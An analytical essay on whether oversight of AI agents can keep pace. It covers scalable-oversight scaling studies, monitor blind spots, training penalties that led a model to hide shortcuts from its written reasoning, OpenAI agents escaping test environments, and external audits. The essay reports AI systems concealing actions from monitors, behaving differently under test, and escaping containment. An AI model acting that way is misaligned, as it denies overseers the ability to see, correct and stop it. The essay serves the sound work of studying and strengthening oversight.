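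Urgent alerts need people on duty at all hours. When OpenAI's system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. This rule is practical only if urgent alerts are rare. If all 10,000 daily cases in the example needed such a response and each took the full half hour, the company would need 208 reviewers working at all times.

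Stopping an AI agent until each alert about it is resolved has a big advantage over court procedures, which let undecided lawsuits build up in a backlog. Too many alerts mean lost work, which a company notices quickly. The danger is that managers tired of losing work will ask for a less sensitive monitor.

### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight holds up when the system under supervision is more capable than its supervisor. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

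1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Each language model received two ratings in each game, one as the overseer and one as the side trying to defeat the overseer. The team compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model has mastered the game. Ratings in a simple counting game followed that pattern.

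The slope of the rising part is how many points of game skill a model gains for each point of general ability. If the overseer's slope is steeper than its opponent's, the overseer gains ground when both gain the same amount of general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Overseer's success when 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
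| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group by talking and voting | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseer | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because the faults they inserted were more likely to work. Among faults that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the inspector. This is mildly encouraging, but the faults were simple, and a person could often have spotted them immediately.

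The last column assumes nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks a still stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Splitting the gap between the first overseer and the final system into steps helps only when the task favours the overseer. Suppose the gap is 800 points of general ability and each point adds one point of game skill. If the task gives overseers an 800-point advantage over equally able opponents, a single check across the whole gap succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 400 points succeed 91% of the time each, or 83% together, and four steps of 200 points reach 88%. If the task favours neither side, a single check succeeds 1% of the time and two steps succeed 0.8% of the time.

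In three of the four games, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so they should do better as all models improve, provided the gap between the two sides doesn't widen. But overseers usually lost when they were 400 points behind. The ratings come from models available in early 2025, which acted deceptively because the researchers told them to. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real oversight could involve models that learned to deceive over a long period of training, and checks that depend on one another.

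Companies can influence the gap by choosing a more capable monitor. They can also change the task, since an overseer's chance of success depends heavily on whether someone has made the work easy to check.

### Work that a machine can check

Mathematical proof is the best example. In the programming language Lean, each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks that it does. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, and both came with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers much like the better-known determinant, but without the minus signs. AI proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the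 permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

A mathematician still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it to confirm that they mean what people intended. If someone defined "method of computing" so badly that nothing met the definition, Lean would accept a proof that no method computes the permanent quickly, because the claim would be trivially true.

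When Lean checks a proof, a person only has to read the theorem's statement, which takes as long for a proof of a thousand lines as for one of a million. This is true however capable or trustworthy the proof's author is. A complaint body, by contrast, has more to check when a letter runs to 200 pages. The number of theorems can still become a burden, since each has its own statement and someone has to decide which ones are worth reading.

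Much of alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, falls short of this standard but still produces measurable results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers, proposing training methods and data to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks already measured each failure, so an agent could try an idea, read the score and try again. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures in small open models while largely preserving the models' general abilities, and they beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

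Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that alignment evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, so a better score may not mean a better-behaved model. The team also did not test whether the improvements would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a company would normally do next.

Another experiment applied the same approach to a problem in scalable oversight, which is how a weak model can teach a strong one without holding it back. The measure, called performance gap recovered, is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers to learn from. If the teacher scores 60% and the student would have scored 80% with correct answers, a value of 0.23 means the student scores about 65%, and 0.97 means about 79%.

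Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that, on a set of chat data, a method tuned by human researchers recovered 0.23 of the performance gap between a weak supervising model and a stronger one. Nine AI agents working in parallel reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined research, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per hour of research. The agents could improve so fast because the experimenters had the correct answers and could score every attempt. A company that needs a weak model to supervise a much stronger one won't have those answers, so whether the method would work there still has to be tested.

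Cheap research also creates work for reviewers. Blockchain News notes that the bottleneck in safety research could move from generating ideas to evaluating them. It adds that Anthropic itself warns of "alien science", valid results that people can't easily understand or check. At $22 an hour, a laboratory can produce far more proposals than its senior staff can read, just as a chatbot can produce more complaints than an ombudsman can read.

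### Judging research proposals

AI does not yet help much with that reading. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can identify the better of two AI safety research proposals. It scores each model by how often the model agrees with experienced researchers, because there is no correct answer to look up.

The team needed a lot of human effort to produce reliable labels. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored them individually from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the text. Agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% for judgments that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards, and to 77% when the team also required a gap of at least two points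 between the proposals, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been no better than chance, but it was very probably worse than the experts. Nearly all the other models, including some of the best at other work, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) reports a rerun with newer models, which again scored around chance, except for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored below it. A model that guessed on 92 pairs could easily score a few points under 50%, so Astra's low score doesn't necessarily mean its judgment is worse than random.

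The comparison may be a little unfair to the models. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that came from different research questions, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question it was given. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% is an estimate, and it rises to 83% if only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals are counted. Since the experts' judgments are the standard, a model with better judgment would be marked wrong when it correctly disagreed with them.

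Still, a tool with these scores can't take over the experts' work. If 13 judges were each right 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right 77% of the time. Thirteen copies of one model would not help, because they would make largely the same mistakes.

Research proposals are one of many tasks with this problem. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out that no practical experiment can settle disagreements about much of the work people would like AI to do on AI risk, such as planning for systems that don't exist yet. They built three sets of questions to measure how well models handle arguments of this kind. Better measurement would help companies decide how much of this work to entrust to AI, but it also depends on scarce expert judgment.

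### Penalties on written reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning depends on the agent writing down what matters, and training can easily change whether it does. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

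Training strengthens whatever leads to a higher score. Here, a model could avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut, or by taking it and omitting it from the reasoning. Omitting it can be the smaller change, since the shortcut still helps with the task. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Companies that dropped negative words from their reports once software was reading them had a similar incentive, but their managers had to work out what the software detected, whereas training finds such adjustments automatically.

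Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This rule protects the monitor's evidence but limits its use, because a developer who finds bad behaviour in the reasoning can't simply train the model until it disappears from there. Choosing between models can still put indirect pressure on the reasoning. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alerts, it may have chosen the best-behaved version or the one that writes the least about what it is doing.

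Even without such accidents, written reasoning may be an incomplete guide. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including some from Anthropic, has found that it does not always reflect a model's actual aims. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's tests and risks, reported a substantial decline in how well people and monitors can follow its reasoning, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). It was also the first model that OpenAI placed in its highest category of cybersecurity risk, which makes it more important to be able to monitor its reasoning.

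Detectors that read a model's internal activity don't rely on what it writes, so there is good reason to run them alongside monitors that read its writing. These detectors would probably also become less reliable if a developer rewarded a model for not setting them off.

### Blind spots in common

Using a newer model as the monitor narrows the gap in skill, but a monitor closely related to the agent may overlook the same things. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The researchers gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle was good at detecting the other model's fixation and poor at detecting its own. A test with 20 models that each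 had a secret word showed the same pattern.

These quirks were planted in fairly small models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the systems companies use. The cause is plausible, though. An oracle that starts out with a bias toward submarines would treat signs of that bias as normal. A flaw that entered a family of models through shared training data could be equally hard for any model in that family to detect.

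Adding more monitors helps less when they share blind spots. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and either can raise an alert. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, 10% still get through and the second monitor adds nothing.

Judges share prejudices too, but they differ in age, training and experience, and appeals go to different judges. A company can imitate this by using monitors from another developer, or at least by building them from a model that hasn't gone through the same later training. The second option is easier because few companies will want to show a competitor their agents' work. Monitors are also easier to test than judges, because a company can plant a known quirk in a copy of its model and see whether the monitor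 finds it.

### Stopping the inflow

Unlike a court, which has to accept whatever people file, an AI company decides how many agents to run and when to train a new model, so it can reduce the monitor's workload to zero. OpenAI has done this more than once. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running its most capable models on research computers in any job that could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from scores on their attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

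The security upgrades that followed the July attack were not enough. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents escaped their secure test environment again in September. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company resumed after moving this work into offline environments and using its strongest models to search those environments for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

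Speed is important because people take time to order a response. Under the August rules, an alert could arrive 30 minutes after the monitors detected a problem, and staff had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent that takes one action a second could take 3,600 in that hour. Containment, which limits what an agent can reach, therefore has to hold while the overseer decides.

The power to pause helps only if a developer is willing to use it. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it argues that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to others, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has proposed limits for every developer, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model, but leaves open what the threshold should be and how to pass. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier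 AI training* proposes that a company should have to document the evidence that a major training run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it cannot yet do this as rigorously as the aviation industry does.

A pause is also harder once a model is in use, because customers then decide how many agents to run, and stopping them would interrupt their businesses. A developer can still slow use by raising prices or setting limits, which a complaints body often can't do. The developer loses both options if it has published the model for anyone to download.

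AI oversight also differs from the courts in that the costs of both sides fall together. US litigants took up AI well before judges did, but a company can use a cheaper or better model for its monitors on the same day as for its agents. If the price of computing halves and the company runs twice as many agents, it can run twice as much monitoring for the same money. In the contest between two litigants with AI, the judge had ten times as many pages to read because only writing had become cheaper. When a machine does the reading, that becomes cheaper too. The automated part of oversight can therefore keep up with sheer volume almost by default, as long as the company keeps paying the extra 20% or so, and the pressure falls on the steps left to people.

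### Outside auditors

A company that monitors its own agents has a reason to be lenient. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to outside checks (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that they committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

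The accord behind these dates is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The auditors are also supposed to be in place a month before the minimum standards, which is an odd order. Financial auditors have detailed rules to apply and a regulator that inspects their work. The new auditors will start with neither, unless the January standards turn out to be unusually precise, and the companies they audit will presumably pay them.

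Good evidence will also be hard to get. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the available methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It explains how each falls short. For example, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Nearly all the records also come from the company itself. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts with its bank, but nobody outside an AI company holds an independent account of what its agents did. The nearest equivalent might be the operator of a data centre, whose records could reveal a large training run that the company had left out of its own. Those records wouldn't show what the model did during the run, and some of the six own their data centres.

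Auditors may also need AI to review millions of records. If they use the client's own model, they could miss the same errors it missed.

Outside testing can still be very useful when the testers have enough access. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports several gaps, including that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. Rules OpenAI announced in August require monitoring of all such runs that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, which came before GPT-6 Astra. Checking the company's paperwork might have confirmed that a monitoring system existed without revealing what it left out.

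### Can oversight keep pace?

A persuasive argument for optimism is that a harmful plan usually takes many steps, and the monitor has a chance to notice each one. If a plan requires 20 harmful actions and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of detecting each, it will catch at least one 88% of the time. A monitor can therefore miss most harmful actions and still usually detect the plan. The success rates in the four games don't account for this, because each game ends with one verdict.

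Cost need not prevent oversight. Monitoring AI agents with 20% as much computing as the agents themselves use is a moderate expense for a company that takes the risk seriously, and such a company could spend more. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. If AI can also do alignment research at $22 an hour, oversight methods could improve about as fast as the systems they are used on, at least where someone can measure the results.

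However, a monitor that catches a random 10% of harmful actions is very different from one that always misses a particular kind. If all 20 steps of the plan are of that kind, the chance of catching it is close to zero, however many steps there are. An agent capable enough to recognise what a monitor looks for would also choose actions the monitor is likely to miss.

Some failures may be permanent as well. A court that wrongly dismisses a case can reopen it, but a company may be unable to recover a model that has copied itself elsewhere. Engels and colleagues work out what this implies. If each round of oversight fails with probability p and a single failure is irreversible, the chance of still being in control after n rounds is

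(1 − p)^n.

With a 1% risk of failure per round, the chance of getting through every round without a failure falls below half after 69 rounds. A company that trains more models every year goes through the rounds faster, so keeping the success rate steady is not enough. The risk per round would have to fall at least as fast as the number of rounds per year grows. The formula is deliberately pessimistic because it treats every failure as final. OpenAI's agents broke out twice in 2026, and both times the company could still stop the work and repair its defences.

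The outcome probably depends most on how much of the agents' work someone can check. For code with good tests, proofs in Lean and breaches of clear security rules, more capable monitors should keep up with more capable agents, and people can concentrate on the few doubtful cases. For research strategy, long-range plans and the question of whether a new model is safe to train, it took four of the human experts and a discussion to reach moderate agreement, and AI judges have so far added little. Companies will also be most tempted to hand these decisions to AI, because waiting for people would slow everything else down.
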